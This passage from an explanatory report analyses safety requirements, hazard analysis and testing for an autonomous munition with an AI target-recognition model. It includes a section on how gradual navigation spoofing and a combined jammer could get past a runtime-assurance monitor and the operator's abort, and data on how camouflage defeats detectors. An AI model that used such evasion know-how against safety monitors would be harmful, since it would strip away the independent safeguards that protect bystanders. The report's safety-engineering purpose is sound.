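| Every impact falls inside the box. | Fly munitions with inert warheads at vehicles that drive across the boundary, with and without false navigation signals. | One impact outside |
| No impact comes after the time limit. | Feed late nominations to the engagement logic on a bench, then repeat some in flight. | One late impact |
| The munition breaks off if an abort arrives at least 3 seconds before impact. | Send aborts at different points in the dive, including under partial jamming. | One received abort that has no effect |
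| If the munition loses its position, it ends the engagement and flies to the disposal field. | Cut navigation while the munition is searching, tracking and diving. | One attack that continues |
| The model nominates at least 90% of tanks per search. | Fly over tanks in each condition that the envelope lists. | A rate below 90% in any listed condition |
| The model nominates no more than 6 in 10,000 other vehicles per search. | Use new images of the stated vehicle mix, then check a sample in flight. | Too many errors to support the claimed rate |
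| The model meets the same limit for tracked ambulances alone. | Show ambulances from several armies, with clear, dirty and missing markings. | Too many errors among ambulances |

A munition could meet every requirement and still be a poor weapon, for example if it took so long to find tanks that they had usually left. The Department of Defense's September guidebook describes a complementary approach called task-based certification, in which testers judge whether the system can carry out a whole task in realistic scenarios and certify it only for the tasks it can do. The department concedes that such scenarios are expensive to build and that judging them can be subjective. The separate requirements remain useful because they help engineers identify which part failed.

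### Too broad, too narrow and untestable

"The munition shall avoid harming civilians" is too broad because it covers the model, the warhead, the operator and the choice of box, so testers could not tell from a failure what to fix. It has to be split into several requirements. One might be "No fragment shall carry enough energy to kill beyond 40 metres from the impact," which testers can check by exploding warheads inside a ring of panels. Another could then be that the edge of the box must be more than 40 metres from the nearest house.

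The requirement "The model shall label an object a tank only if it detects tracks, a turret and a gun barrel" is too narrow because it describes how a person might recognise a tank. It would rule out a tank whose tracks are hidden in tall grass, yet an excavator might satisfy it with its tracks, rotating cab and long arm. A neural network may also have no separate step for finding a turret. A better version states the required performance: "Inside the envelope, the model shall nominate at least 90% of tanks and no more than 6 in 10,000 tracked construction machines." The February guidebook similarly treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not be an explicit requirement.

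Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase works as policy, but a tester can't measure "appropriate". The February guidebook says the phrase will have to become a testable hypothesis but doesn't supply one. For the munition, one might be: "When the display shows a bus within 100 metres of the target at least 15 seconds before impact, 95% of trained operators shall stop the attack in time."

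The new sentence covers much less than the old one. It omits whether the commander understood the weapon well enough to launch it. That needs a separate test, such as giving commanders a set of proposed boxes and seeing whether they reject the ones outside the envelope.

### Who sets the acceptable rate

The arithmetic does not show that 1% is the right limit. Testers can measure an error rate, but Richard and colleagues leave it to the authority that fields the system to decide whether that rate is acceptable. That authority makes its final decision late, while the contractor needs a limit before choosing a camera.

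The service that wants the munition would have to propose a figure. Under the directive, the first senior review checks for plans to test the weapon to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. That review is a good time to explain the proposed figure to officials in plain terms. At 1%, about 10 of every 1,000 attacks would hit something other than a tank. Officials can compare that with the harm from shelling the same field or letting the tanks through.

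The limit also needs protection from later trade-offs. Under the February guidebook, AI programmes are expected to offset a shortfall in one required figure with a surplus in another, as long as the mission still succeeds. That is sensible for speed and range. But if a programme office accepts more wrong attacks in return for finding more tanks, the harm falls on bystanders, who have no say in the decision.

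### Human performance as the standard

One way to choose a number is to base it on how well people do the same job. The September guidebook recommends human performance standards, under which an autonomous system should match or exceed a trained operator. This approach is attractive because armies already accept a gunner's error rate, at least implicitly, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes in the same situations would save lives.

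The February guidebook, from the same office, is much more doubtful. It calls requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" difficult to establish, because it is unclear whether the comparison is with the best person or the average one, or with people's peak or typical performance. It describes human baselines as "ill-defined" and says they vary especially widely on the kinds of tasks AI is likely to take over. The September guidebook acknowledges that the method assumes relevant human standards exist, which may not be true, and that the tools for applying it are still in development.

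A human standard can also be too lenient. Suppose that gunners who look at the munition's images mistake 1% of other vehicles for tanks, and the model mistakes 0.9%. The model makes fewer of these mistakes than the gunners, but in the box with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles, 13% of its nominations would be wrong. A real gunner would seldom fire on the image alone, and might know where the enemy is, wait for a clearer view or ask someone on the radio.

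Munitions that share a model are also more likely than human gunners to repeat each other's errors. If one gunner mistakes a certain harvester for a tank, the next may not, but every munition with the same model is likely to make that mistake throughout the harvest.

Human performance therefore seems more useful as evidence for setting the requirement than as the requirement itself. The army could show trained soldiers the same images under time pressure, measure their error rate, and set the munition's maximum error rate no higher than theirs. The contract would then contain a fixed number, which would prevent disputes years later about which soldiers the munition had to outperform.

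### Why published policy gives few numbers

Like the directive, the September guidebook gives no acceptable rate. It suggests counting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions, and using the trend in those counts to estimate when a system will reach "a suitable level of performance".

There are good reasons not to publish a single figure for all weapons. A gun that shoots down missiles over open sea puts far fewer bystanders at risk than a munition that searches farmland. Even for one munition, the same mistake rate produced 1% wrong nominations in one box and 12% in another. Secrecy is probably also a factor, since an enemy who knew the munition's error rates would know how many decoys to buy. Reluctance to state how many mistaken killings are acceptable may be another.

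Another reason is that the underlying research is unfinished. The directive lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the research and development priorities that a senior official oversees, but it does not set them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) urges AI researchers to help define performance thresholds for weapons that use machine learning.

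The department could still publish a method, such as a standard way to state the vehicle mix, the unit of counting and the share of wrong attacks. Without one, much is left to each programme office. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through the department's rules for buying software. They found that the controls specific to AI were scattered across supplementary documents, which left offices to interpret them locally and inconsistently. Two offices buying similar munitions could count errors differently, set different limits, and both believe they had followed the policy.

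## Finding hazards and designing safeguards against them

Engineers search the design for hazards, meaning conditions that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. They do this because they can only write requirements to limit mistakes that somebody has already thought of. For example, they wouldn't test whether the munition can attack based on a 30-second-old sighting until they had noticed that the design allows it. They rate each hazard, then change the design or add safeguards until officials are willing to accept the remaining risk.

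Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to find hazards and design safeguards using the standard method in the department's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. Engineers keep a record of every hazard, its rating, its safeguards, the proof that those safeguards work, and the name of the official who accepted the remaining risk.

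The department has amended the standard once, in September 2023, to cover civilian harm. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that a department-wide plan had asked for safety reviews to consider a way to render a weapon safe, a planned abort after launch, and an adjustable explosive yield. Hales's list of the changes includes none of these features. The main additions are a definition of civilian harm and its inclusion among the kinds of requirements that programmes should look for.

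DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and they describe a full revision, 882F, as a possible next step. The revision does not seem to have come out, since a safety supplement dated 1 May (Department of the Air Force, 2026) still cites 882E.

### Severity and probability

The standard defines a "mishap", the accident that a hazard can cause, as an event that results in unintentional death, injury, damage or environmental harm. The munition causes a mishap if it kills a farmer on a tractor, but not if it kills the crew of an enemy tank, which is what the army launched it to do.

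Engineers give each hazard a severity and a probability. A catastrophic mishap could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. The marginal and negligible levels cover smaller injuries and losses. A matrix then assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability. The numbers in the first column are examples from an appendix, and programmes may set others.

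| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

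Suppose the munition just meets its limit of 1% wrong nominations in the box with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles. Nearly every launch there ends in an attack, so about 1 launch in 100 ends in an attack on something other than a tank. Such an attack could kill someone, so its severity is catastrophic. Its probability is near the border between occasional and probable, and the risk is High in either category. Some of the vehicles would be empty, but even if only one wrong attack in five killed someone, the rate would be 1 in 500 launches and the risk would still be High.

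Even a limit of 1% on launches that kill a bystander would leave the munition in the worst risk class. To bring the risk down to Serious, fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches would have to kill a bystander. Medium would require fewer than 1 in a million, which no test programme could plausibly demonstrate by counting launches.

The result also depends on the unit used to count mishaps. For every 10,000 non-tank vehicles it sees, the same munition mistakes 6 for tanks. If a programme office counted per vehicle rather than per launch, the hazard would be remote and the risk only Serious. The appendix lists missile firings, flight hours and years of service among the possible units, and the standard requires the programme to document its numerical definitions. Launches seem the right unit here because the person who authorises an attack makes decisions about launches.

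A weapon can be allowed even if its risk is high. An official with the right authority must accept the risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it, and a representative of the weapon's users must formally agree if the risk is High or Serious.

### How much control the software has

The Department of Defense considers probability a poor guide to software risk. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick from the record of similar valves, but each program is more or less unique, so the standard does not let them estimate software failure rates from historical data. Instead, they combine the severity of the possible mishap with how much control the software has over hazardous hardware. This gives a criticality level from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the software needs.

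The table shows the levels for software that could contribute to a death. The standard calls the top two categories "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous", but these words mean something different in Directive 3000.09, so referring to the categories by number is less likely to cause confusion.

| Control category | Role of the software | Criticality level | Minimum checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a problem and step in | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety tests |
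| 2 | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | The same |
| 3 | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety tests |
| 4 | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to prevent a mishap | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety tests |
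| 5 | Has no effect on safety | 5 | None |

The munition's engagement logic belongs in category 1 when the enemy jams the abort link, because nobody can then stop an attack. The munition's manufacturer could argue for category 2 when the link works, but both categories lead to criticality level 1 when somebody could die. The operator display also gets level 1, because an operator who sees a bus beside the target has to abort immediately. The recognition model gets level 1 too, because its labels and scores trigger the attack.

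A version in which the operator confirmed every target might drop to level 2, but only if it also had redundant, independent safeguards.

Level 1 work on the 20-minute limit might begin with engineers checking the requirements for when the clock starts. They then examine the architecture for anything that could stop the clock and its backup together, and the design for what happens to the count if the computer restarts in flight. They read the code line by line, for example to see whether the munition can still begin a dive at exactly 20 minutes. Testers then run the code with late nominations.

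A programme manager can decline to pay for some of this work, but the standard then requires the programme to record the software's contribution to the risk as High. The manager must either fund the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. The same applies to missing work on level 2 software, except that the risk is recorded as Serious.

### Where learned software doesn't fit

The same checks reveal much less about the recognition model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from its code. Engineers could read every line without discovering that the model mistakes combine harvesters for tanks. The design may not be at fault either, because nobody specified what a tank looks like.

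The control categories also don't reflect how predictable the software is. A countdown timer and a neural network can both be at level 1 and require the same minimum work. That work could come close to a proof for the timer, but it leaves most of the uncertainty about the network unresolved.

The standard's doubts about failure rates also apply differently to learned software. Testers can show a model thousands of vehicles and count its mistakes, so its error rate is easier to measure than that of a hand-written program with one rare bug. But the rate holds only for vehicles and conditions similar to those tested, and an enemy can change both.

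For AI, the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook adds that developers should keep test data separate from training data, and that testers should include sensor failures and deliberate attacks on the model. Programmes should write down the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment and keep monitoring the model afterwards, because exhaustive testing is impossible. The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording what the software does between receiving a camera image and making a decision. After a failure, these records could help testers tell whether the cause was a coding error, a faulty camera or too few training pictures. The department concedes that these records may not be enough to explain the behaviour of AI components.

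These measures produce better evidence about the model, but they can't make it as dependable as a timer. It seems wiser to assume the model will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the munition accordingly. To do so, engineers need a way to identify accidents that can happen even when nothing is broken.

### Looking for unsafe commands

In traditional hazard analysis, engineers look for parts that can break. To build a fault tree, for instance, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Leveson points out that such tools are 40 to 65 years old and are based on the assumption that component failures cause accidents. Her alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Engineers using it look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not a part has failed.

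*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the idea with a spacecraft whose computer had a rule to switch off the thrusters on landing. As the legs unfolded during the descent, they vibrated, and the computer received a false signal that the craft had touched down. Although the rule was sensible, the false signal led the computer to switch off the thrusters in mid-air.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps:

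1. List the losses that matter, the hazards that could lead to them, and a constraint that would prevent each hazard.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what can command each part of the system and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to apply it for too long or too short a time.
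4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Applied to the munition's "engage" command, the third step gives a list like this:

| Problem with the command | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The munition ignores a tank in the middle of the box. | The mission fails, but no bystander is at risk. |
| Given when it shouldn't be | The object is a bulldozer. | Unintended engagement |
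| Too late | The tank was in the box when the munition found it but has since left. | An explosion where the operator never checked for civilians |
| Wrong order | The munition starts its dive before it has processed an abort signal. | An attack that the operator tried to stop |
| Too long | The dive continues after the model has changed its label from "tank" to "bus". | Unintended engagement |
| Too short | The munition breaks off so low that it can't climb. | A live warhead on the ground |

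Engineers would draw up a similar list for the operator's commands, such as an abort that comes too late to work.

The best evidence for the method in the Department of Defense's guidebook is a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas of a drone controlled by a neural network. The drone had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. A team then applied STPA before the flight tests and found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The team found that the protection meant to keep the drone within its flight limits was inadequate. It also found that it was sometimes unclear whether the human or the software was in control, and that the manoeuvre for handing control back to a human could be unsafe.

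This shows that the ordinary processes missed many problems. It is weaker evidence that STPA was better than the alternatives. Any fresh team with time to look might have found some of the same problems, and Thomas helped to develop the method. Leveson cites controlled studies in which STPA found more causes than older techniques, but she is also judging her own method.

STPA's results also depend heavily on who does the analysis, and they contain no probabilities, so engineers can't enter them directly into the risk matrix. The method's great advantage for the munition is that engineers can use it before a detailed design exists.

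### An "engage" command after the tank has left the box

The late command in the table is a good example because it could occur even with every part of the munition working correctly. The loss is the death of people outside the area the commander meant to attack. The hazard is a dive that will end outside that area, and the constraint is that every impact must fall inside it.

In the control structure, the engagement logic commands the wings and the fuse. It can't observe the tank directly, so it compares the tank's stored position, which the munition calculates from a camera image and its own location, with a stored map of the box. The command is unsafe when the stored data place the tank inside the box but the tank is outside it.

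A useful checklist of how this can happen is in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*. It includes late or missing feedback, faulty control rules, inaccurate sensors, wrong outside information and broken components. For the munition, they might look like this:

- Late feedback: the tank drives behind some trees, and the munition issues "engage" 30 seconds later from the last stored position. At 40 km/h, the tank has moved about 330 metres.
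- A faulty rule: the engagement logic checks the box when the model first nominates the tank, but not again after the munition has turned to line up its dive.
- An inaccurate sensor: an enemy transmitter shifts the munition's calculated position by 300 metres, which shifts the tank's calculated position as well.
- Wrong outside information: the operator moves one edge of the box after launch to exclude a road, but jamming blocks the update.
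- A broken component: a failing memory chip delays the images.

A search for broken parts would find the memory chip and possibly the navigation error, but it could easily miss the trees and the badly timed check.

The obvious constraint is "the munition shall not engage a target outside the box". That is correct but doesn't help a programmer, because the munition has only an estimate of where the tank was a moment ago. The 100-metre margin in the requirements covers only errors in that estimate, so it has to grow to allow for the tank's movement as well. If *e* is the largest error in the estimated position, *v* the tank's top speed, *a* the age of the last sighting and *d* the length of the dive, the tank has to be at least this far inside the edge when the dive begins:

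$$m = e + v(a + d)$$

With an error of 100 metres, a speed of 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), a sighting 1 second old and a dive of 15 seconds, the margin is about 280 metres. The munition can then start attacks only in the inner 4.4 km by 4.4 km of the box, which excludes about 21% of the box's area. If the rule allowed sightings up to 30 seconds old, the margin would be 600 metres and would exclude 42% of the area. A strict age limit on sightings therefore makes the munition safer and lets it start attacks across more of the box.

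Tanks can go faster than 40 km/h on a road, so the munition should check again during the dive. The last useful check comes 3 seconds before impact, the latest point at which the requirements say an abort must work. With a sighting 1 second old, the tank then has to be at least 145 metres inside the edge. The full constraint might read:

"The munition shall start a dive only if it has sighted the target within the last second and the target is at least 280 metres inside the box. Until 3 seconds before impact, it shall break off if the target comes within 145 metres of the edge or if it has no sighting from the last second."

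A tank that starts 280 metres inside the edge and drives towards it at 60 km/h would trigger the break-off, and testers can check this with a remotely driven vehicle. The army could instead use a margin of 145 metres at the start of the dive. This would cut the loss of area to about 11%, but the munition would abandon more dives. In both versions, the constraint protects people only while the position error is below 100 metres.

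### The order of preference

The standard lists five kinds of remedy for a hazard, from most to least effective. Engineers should use a lower one only when those above it are not feasible or don't reduce the risk enough. The examples below deal with one hazard, an attack after the 20-minute limit, when the operator's information about the box is out of date.

1. **Remove the hazard by choosing a different design.** A battery that goes flat soon after 20 minutes makes an attack an hour late impossible, whatever the software does.
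2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** A faster munition could search the box in 10 minutes, so the information would never be as old.
3. **Add an engineered safeguard.** A separate timer could cut power to the fuse at 20 minutes.
4. **Add a warning.** The display could flash at 18 minutes to prompt the operator to send an abort.
5. **Rely on procedures and training.** The manual could tell operators to check the box for civilians just before launch.

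A remedy rarely removes the whole hazard. For example, a battery that has to last 20 minutes in winter might last 25 in summer, so the munition could still attack 5 minutes late and needs the timer as well.

For hazards that could kill or seriously injure people, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone. It also forbids engineers to record a hazard as "eliminated" on the basis of training or warnings. The display's warning, for example, is useless if the operator is looking at another munition or the abort link is down.

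Weapon designers can't fully follow the order of precedence for reducing hazards, because the most dangerous part is the warhead and the army wants it to be dangerous. The standard also calls for the lowest acceptable risk only "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". Much of the work on an autonomous weapon therefore goes into engineered safeguards. These can be very effective, but each can fail in ways its designers have to look for.

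### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance puts a simple, well-tested monitor around a complicated controller. The monitor compares the system's behaviour with fixed limits and takes over if the system is about to break one. In the munition, a small program could check the position, the clock and the abort signal many times a second, and disarm the fuse if any of them were out of bounds, however the recognition model had reached its label. The Department of Defense recommends this mainly for testing risky software without losing the aircraft, but a programme can keep the monitor in the fielded weapon.

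A monitor can enforce only limits that it can measure. It can check that the munition is inside the permitted box by comparing numbers, but to judge from a picture that a target is not an ambulance, it would need its own recognition model. Runtime assurance therefore constrains where and when the munition attacks much more than what it attacks. The department adds that safe limits are hard to define when many variables interact, and that the monitor uses computing power and must itself be verified.

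The monitor also needs its own source of position, because a false satellite signal would give the same wrong position to the munition and to any monitor that shared its receiver. An inertial sensor, which works out position from the munition's own movements, needs no outside signal, but its errors grow with time, which limits its value as a check. If they grow by up to 20 metres a minute, the monitor has to tolerate a disagreement between the two positions of 100 metres after 5 minutes and 400 metres after 20 to avoid constant false alarms.

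A sudden jump of 600 metres would stand out, but an enemy who shifted the false position by 15 metres a minute would stay within the tolerance for the whole flight and move the munition 300 metres by the end. The designers would have to assume a position error of 400 metres late in the flight, rather than 100. The margin would then be almost 580 metres, and the munition could start attacks in only 59% of the box.

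An appendix to the standard suggests rating a software fault by how many safeguards remain to stop an accident. If the fault leaves no independent interlock (a device that blocks a dangerous action), the risk is High. With one interlock or human action left, it is Serious, with two Medium, and with three Low. Suppose a bug disables the engagement logic's own check of the box. The monitor and the operator's abort remain, which suggests Medium. But a single enemy truck could carry both a jammer and a transmitter of false navigation signals. The false signals would mislead a monitor that shares the receiver and put a false position on the operator's display, while the jammer would block the abort. The munition would then have no independent safeguard left, so the risk should be rated High.

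### Isolating the critical code

Code isolation is the department's name for keeping the safety rules separate from the recognition model and other software. Its guidebook recommends separate development environments as well as separate modules. The main benefit for testers is speed, since they test changes to critical code thoroughly but need only limited tests for changes elsewhere.

The munition could run its area, time-limit and abort rules on one small processor and the recognition model on another. The rules would then still work if the model froze. If both shared a processor, the model might use so much processing time on a demanding scene that the munition responded to an abort signal several seconds late.

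Isolation doesn't protect the rules from bad information. If the model's processor sends the tank's position without the time of the sighting, the isolated code can't detect that the position is 30 seconds old. It will apply the rule correctly to the old position and allow the attack. The message between the two processors needs as much scrutiny as the code on either side.

A subtler danger is that engineers come to treat everything outside the isolated part as harmless. A retrained recognition model can't alter the clock, but it can start labelling ambulances as tanks, so engineers should never limit its testing to the quick checks meant for a change of colour on the display.

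### Limits outside the AI

Limits on where and when a system can operate work best when hand-written rules or separate hardware enforce them. A hand-written rule is short enough to check completely, whereas a learned controller might obey the limits in every test and still break them in a situation nobody tested.

These limits usually fail because of bad inputs from people or other components. An operator may enter the coordinates of yesterday's box. Two map systems may disagree by a few hundred metres, so the box on the display doesn't match the one in the munition. A brief loss of power at minute 15 might restart the computer and reset its clock to zero, which would let the munition search for targets until minute 35. Before launch, the munition could send back its stored coordinates and have the box drawn on the map for the operator to check. A counter with its own small battery, which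 starts once and can't be reset in flight, would keep time through a restart.

### Safe defaults

A safe default is what the system does when it loses something it needs. The simplest way to build one is to make the dangerous action depend on continuous permission. For example, a munition's fuse could stay disarmed unless it kept receiving a signal that the position, time and processor were all in order. A cut wire or a crashed program would then disarm it, whereas a fuse designed to stay armed until it received a signal to disarm would remain armed if the wire were cut.

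Each kind of loss needs its own default, and the defaults can fail too:

| Loss | Default | How the default can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Abort link | Attack only in the first five minutes after launch, then break off | A cheap jammer protects the tanks, so commanders press for the default to be turned off. |
| Satellite navigation | Disarm, then steer to the disposal field by inertial sensor | After 20 minutes the munition may miss the field by 400 metres. |
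| Cameras | Disarm and fly to the disposal field | A family may have moved into the field since the operator picked it. |
| Main processor | The fuse loses its signal and disarms | The munition falls wherever it is, with explosive still on board. |

The second row shows a gap in the munition's requirements. The munition must fly to the disposal field if it loses track of its position, but it can't find the field without knowing its position unless it has another way to navigate. An early STPA should catch this kind of conflict, because it involves identifying the information each command needs.

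### Anti-tamper measures

Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms in proportion to the potential consequences of an unauthorised party interfering with the weapon. Some munitions will land unexploded, and the enemy will take them apart. An enemy that recovered the recognition model could test decoys against it at leisure. More seriously, someone with access to the factory or depot could change the list of targets.

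Engineers can encrypt the stored software, fit seals that show whether anyone has opened the case, and design the munition to wipe its memory if someone does. They can also make it reject software without a valid digital signature, a code that shows who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature doesn't prevent a technician from loading the wrong file, such as last year's model or software for a different version of the munition. Anti-tamper measures can also interfere with other safety work. Memory that wipes itself may destroy the only record of why a munition dived at a bus, and a case that resists opening may put a bomb disposal team at greater risk. Designers can reduce the conflict by storing the flight record apart from the secret software and giving disposal teams an external connector that disarms the fuse.

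### The Golden Horde test

A US Air Force trial shows a fallback at work in real weapons. Golden Horde was a programme to make bombs share information and divide targets among themselves after release. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies* describes its first flight test, which it dates to 15 December 2020. (McRell (2021), in *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs*, gives 13 December.)

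An F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs, which communicated with each other and detected a jammer of satellite navigation. Under rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, the jammer was not the highest-priority target, so the bombs selected two others. But the weapon software had been loaded improperly, and the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, so both bombs hit what the laboratory calls a "fail-safe target location".

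The laboratory therefore confirms the main story, including the software error and the preset point. It doesn't explain whether engineers designed the fallback for this kind of fault or the navigation systems simply kept their last coordinates. This matters because a deliberate fallback would have its own requirement and tests, while leftover coordinates might have been different on another day.

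In STPA terms, the unsafe control action was a required command that never arrived. The software that chose the targets worked correctly, so it would have passed a test on its own. The fault was in how people had prepared the weapon and in the connection between two of its parts.

The fallback was safe partly because the bombs fell on a test range. In a war, an army would have to choose the preset point before take-off and keep people away from it until the bombs had landed. The invented munition's disposal field has the same weakness, though a disarmed munition is less dangerous than an armed bomb.

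The Golden Horde team corrected the software fairly quickly and checked it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, in which real weapon electronics run on a bench while a computer simulates the flight. In the second flight test, on 19 February, four bombs found an unexpected target, divided the targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. The programme's principal investigator reports in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb second flight demonstration* (2021) that this test resolved the software problems. A bench test of the exact software load, from choosing a target to moving the fins, costs little compared with dropping a bomb, and the munition should have to pass one after every update.

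## Testing the model that recognises targets

Engineers designed the munition's safeguards assuming that its recognition model would sometimes be wrong. Testers now have to find out how often, about which objects and in what conditions. They can start long before the munition flies, because the model needs only pictures. They show it pictures of tanks and other vehicles, and compare its labels with what was there.

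The result depends heavily on which pictures the testers use. In published tests, the same software has done well on one set of pictures and failed almost completely on another.

### Where the pictures came from

For every training picture, the developer should record the camera, place, date, angle, range and weather, and who labelled the vehicle and how that person knew what it was. Testers can then look for gaps in the data before they run any tests. For instance, if only 40 of 10,000 tank pictures come from the infrared camera, they can expect the model to perform poorly on tanks at night.

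Pictures of things that are not targets need the same care. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that these negative examples often matter as much as pictures of targets. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial images for the US government.

Wrong labels are harder to spot than missing images. If the people who labelled the training set mistook tracked ambulances for troop carriers, the model will learn to make the same mistake. If they also labelled the test set, its wrong answers will be scored as correct. Test labels should therefore come from a record of where each vehicle stood when the images were taken, rather than from someone's interpretation of the images.

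Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, ran into several of these problems. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about the project, told The Wire China that the team had years of old footage but couldn't use it. Military volunteers labelled images inconsistently, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on them. NGA now has a $700 million contract just for labelling.

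The Department of Defense's scale for rating new technology, from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operations), doesn't cover data quality. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model could reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose a separate check that the data are plentiful, varied and accurate enough for the mission. They haven't tried their scheme on a real programme, but a data check costs little compared with a flight trial.

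### Test pictures the developer has never seen

A model nearly always does better on pictures it trained on, so testers need to use different ones. It is better to hold back whole videos, and preferably all the pictures of particular places and individual vehicles, than to set aside a random tenth of the collection. Many of the pictures will be frames from the same few videos, and two frames a fraction of a second apart are almost the same picture. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the test mostly measures memorisation.

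Test data also become less reliable with reuse, because each time a developer sees a score and adjusts the model, the

 model is fitted slightly to the test pictures. The army can use one set for regular feedback and hold back another until the end, but it has to own that second set. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that the Pentagon relies on benchmarks its vendors provide.

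A European defence project has a private test set of 3,316 frames from 80 videos that its members filmed in France and Norway. Only they have access, so no public model can have trained on it. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight families of publicly available detection software in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. On small objects seen from the air, no version scored above 10% in average precision. This measure depends on finding each object, labelling it correctly and drawing a box in the right place, so it isn't the share of objects found.

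"Small" here means smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The 28-pixel tank in the munition's image is small, but a lens that doubled its size would make it medium.

The munition's own model should do better than this, because it would train on military images taken from the air. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial. Their scores also dropped when the software found a tank but drew a box that left out its gun barrel. But they counted cars and tanks as a single class, "vehicle", so they didn't test the distinction that matters most for the munition.

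Each model also received extra training on civilian drone pictures. Under more lenient scoring, one model's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial views but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground views. A team that tested only the condition it was trying to improve would have missed the loss.

### A result for each condition

Testers next group the pictures by the conditions in the operating envelope, such as season, angle, range, smoke and camouflage, and put look-alikes such as harvesters and tracked ambulances in their own groups. For each condition they report recall (the share of tanks the model nominates), precision (the share of its nominations that are tanks) and the share of other vehicles it wrongly nominates.

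The munition's requirements are at least 90% recall and no more than 6 mistakes per 10,000 other vehicles. Suppose a test with 1,000 tanks and 20,000 other vehicles gives these results:

| Condition | Tanks nominated | Others nominated | Recall | Precision | Mistakes per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view, day | 665 of 700 | 3 of 14,000 | 95% | 99.6% | 2 |
| Clear view, night | 186 of 200 | 2 of 4,000 | 93% | 98.9% | 5 |
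| Partly hidden by nets or trees | 60 of 100 | 7 of 2,000 | 60% | 89.6% | 35 |
| All pictures | 911 of 1,000 | 12 of 20,000 | 91% | 98.7% | 6 |

The model passes on its overall results. But when something partly hides the vehicles, it misses 4 tanks in 10 and makes almost six times as many mistakes as the limit allows. In a box with 4 tanks and 60 other vehicles, about 8% of its nominations would then be wrong, against a limit of 1%. The average doesn't show this because only a tenth of the pictures contain partly hidden vehicles. An enemy with enough camouflage nets could partly hide most of its vehicles.

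Real camouflage can greatly reduce a detector's performance. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its average precision was 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on 303 photographs of camouflaged ones. The score was 54.1 with foliage, 60.4 with netting and 75.4 with multi-spectral camouflage, a covering designed to hide a vehicle from other sensors as well as the eye.

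The researchers then used image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to copies of the training photographs. The overall score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. The scores for foliage and netting both rose above 74, but the score for multi-spectral camouflage fell to 70.9. That fall may be due to chance, since results varied by several points between training runs, but it could not be seen in the overall score. When the researchers first adjusted the editing software using 14 real examples, the score reached 79.8 on multi-spectral camouflage but only 64.9 overall.

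It is hard to say whether camouflage would hurt the munition's model more or less than this. The munition's task is easier, since it only has to tell tanks from everything else, while the detector had to tell a Leopard 2 from an M1A2. But the munition has just 28 pixels to work with, while the detector's photographs were mostly close-ups from the ground.

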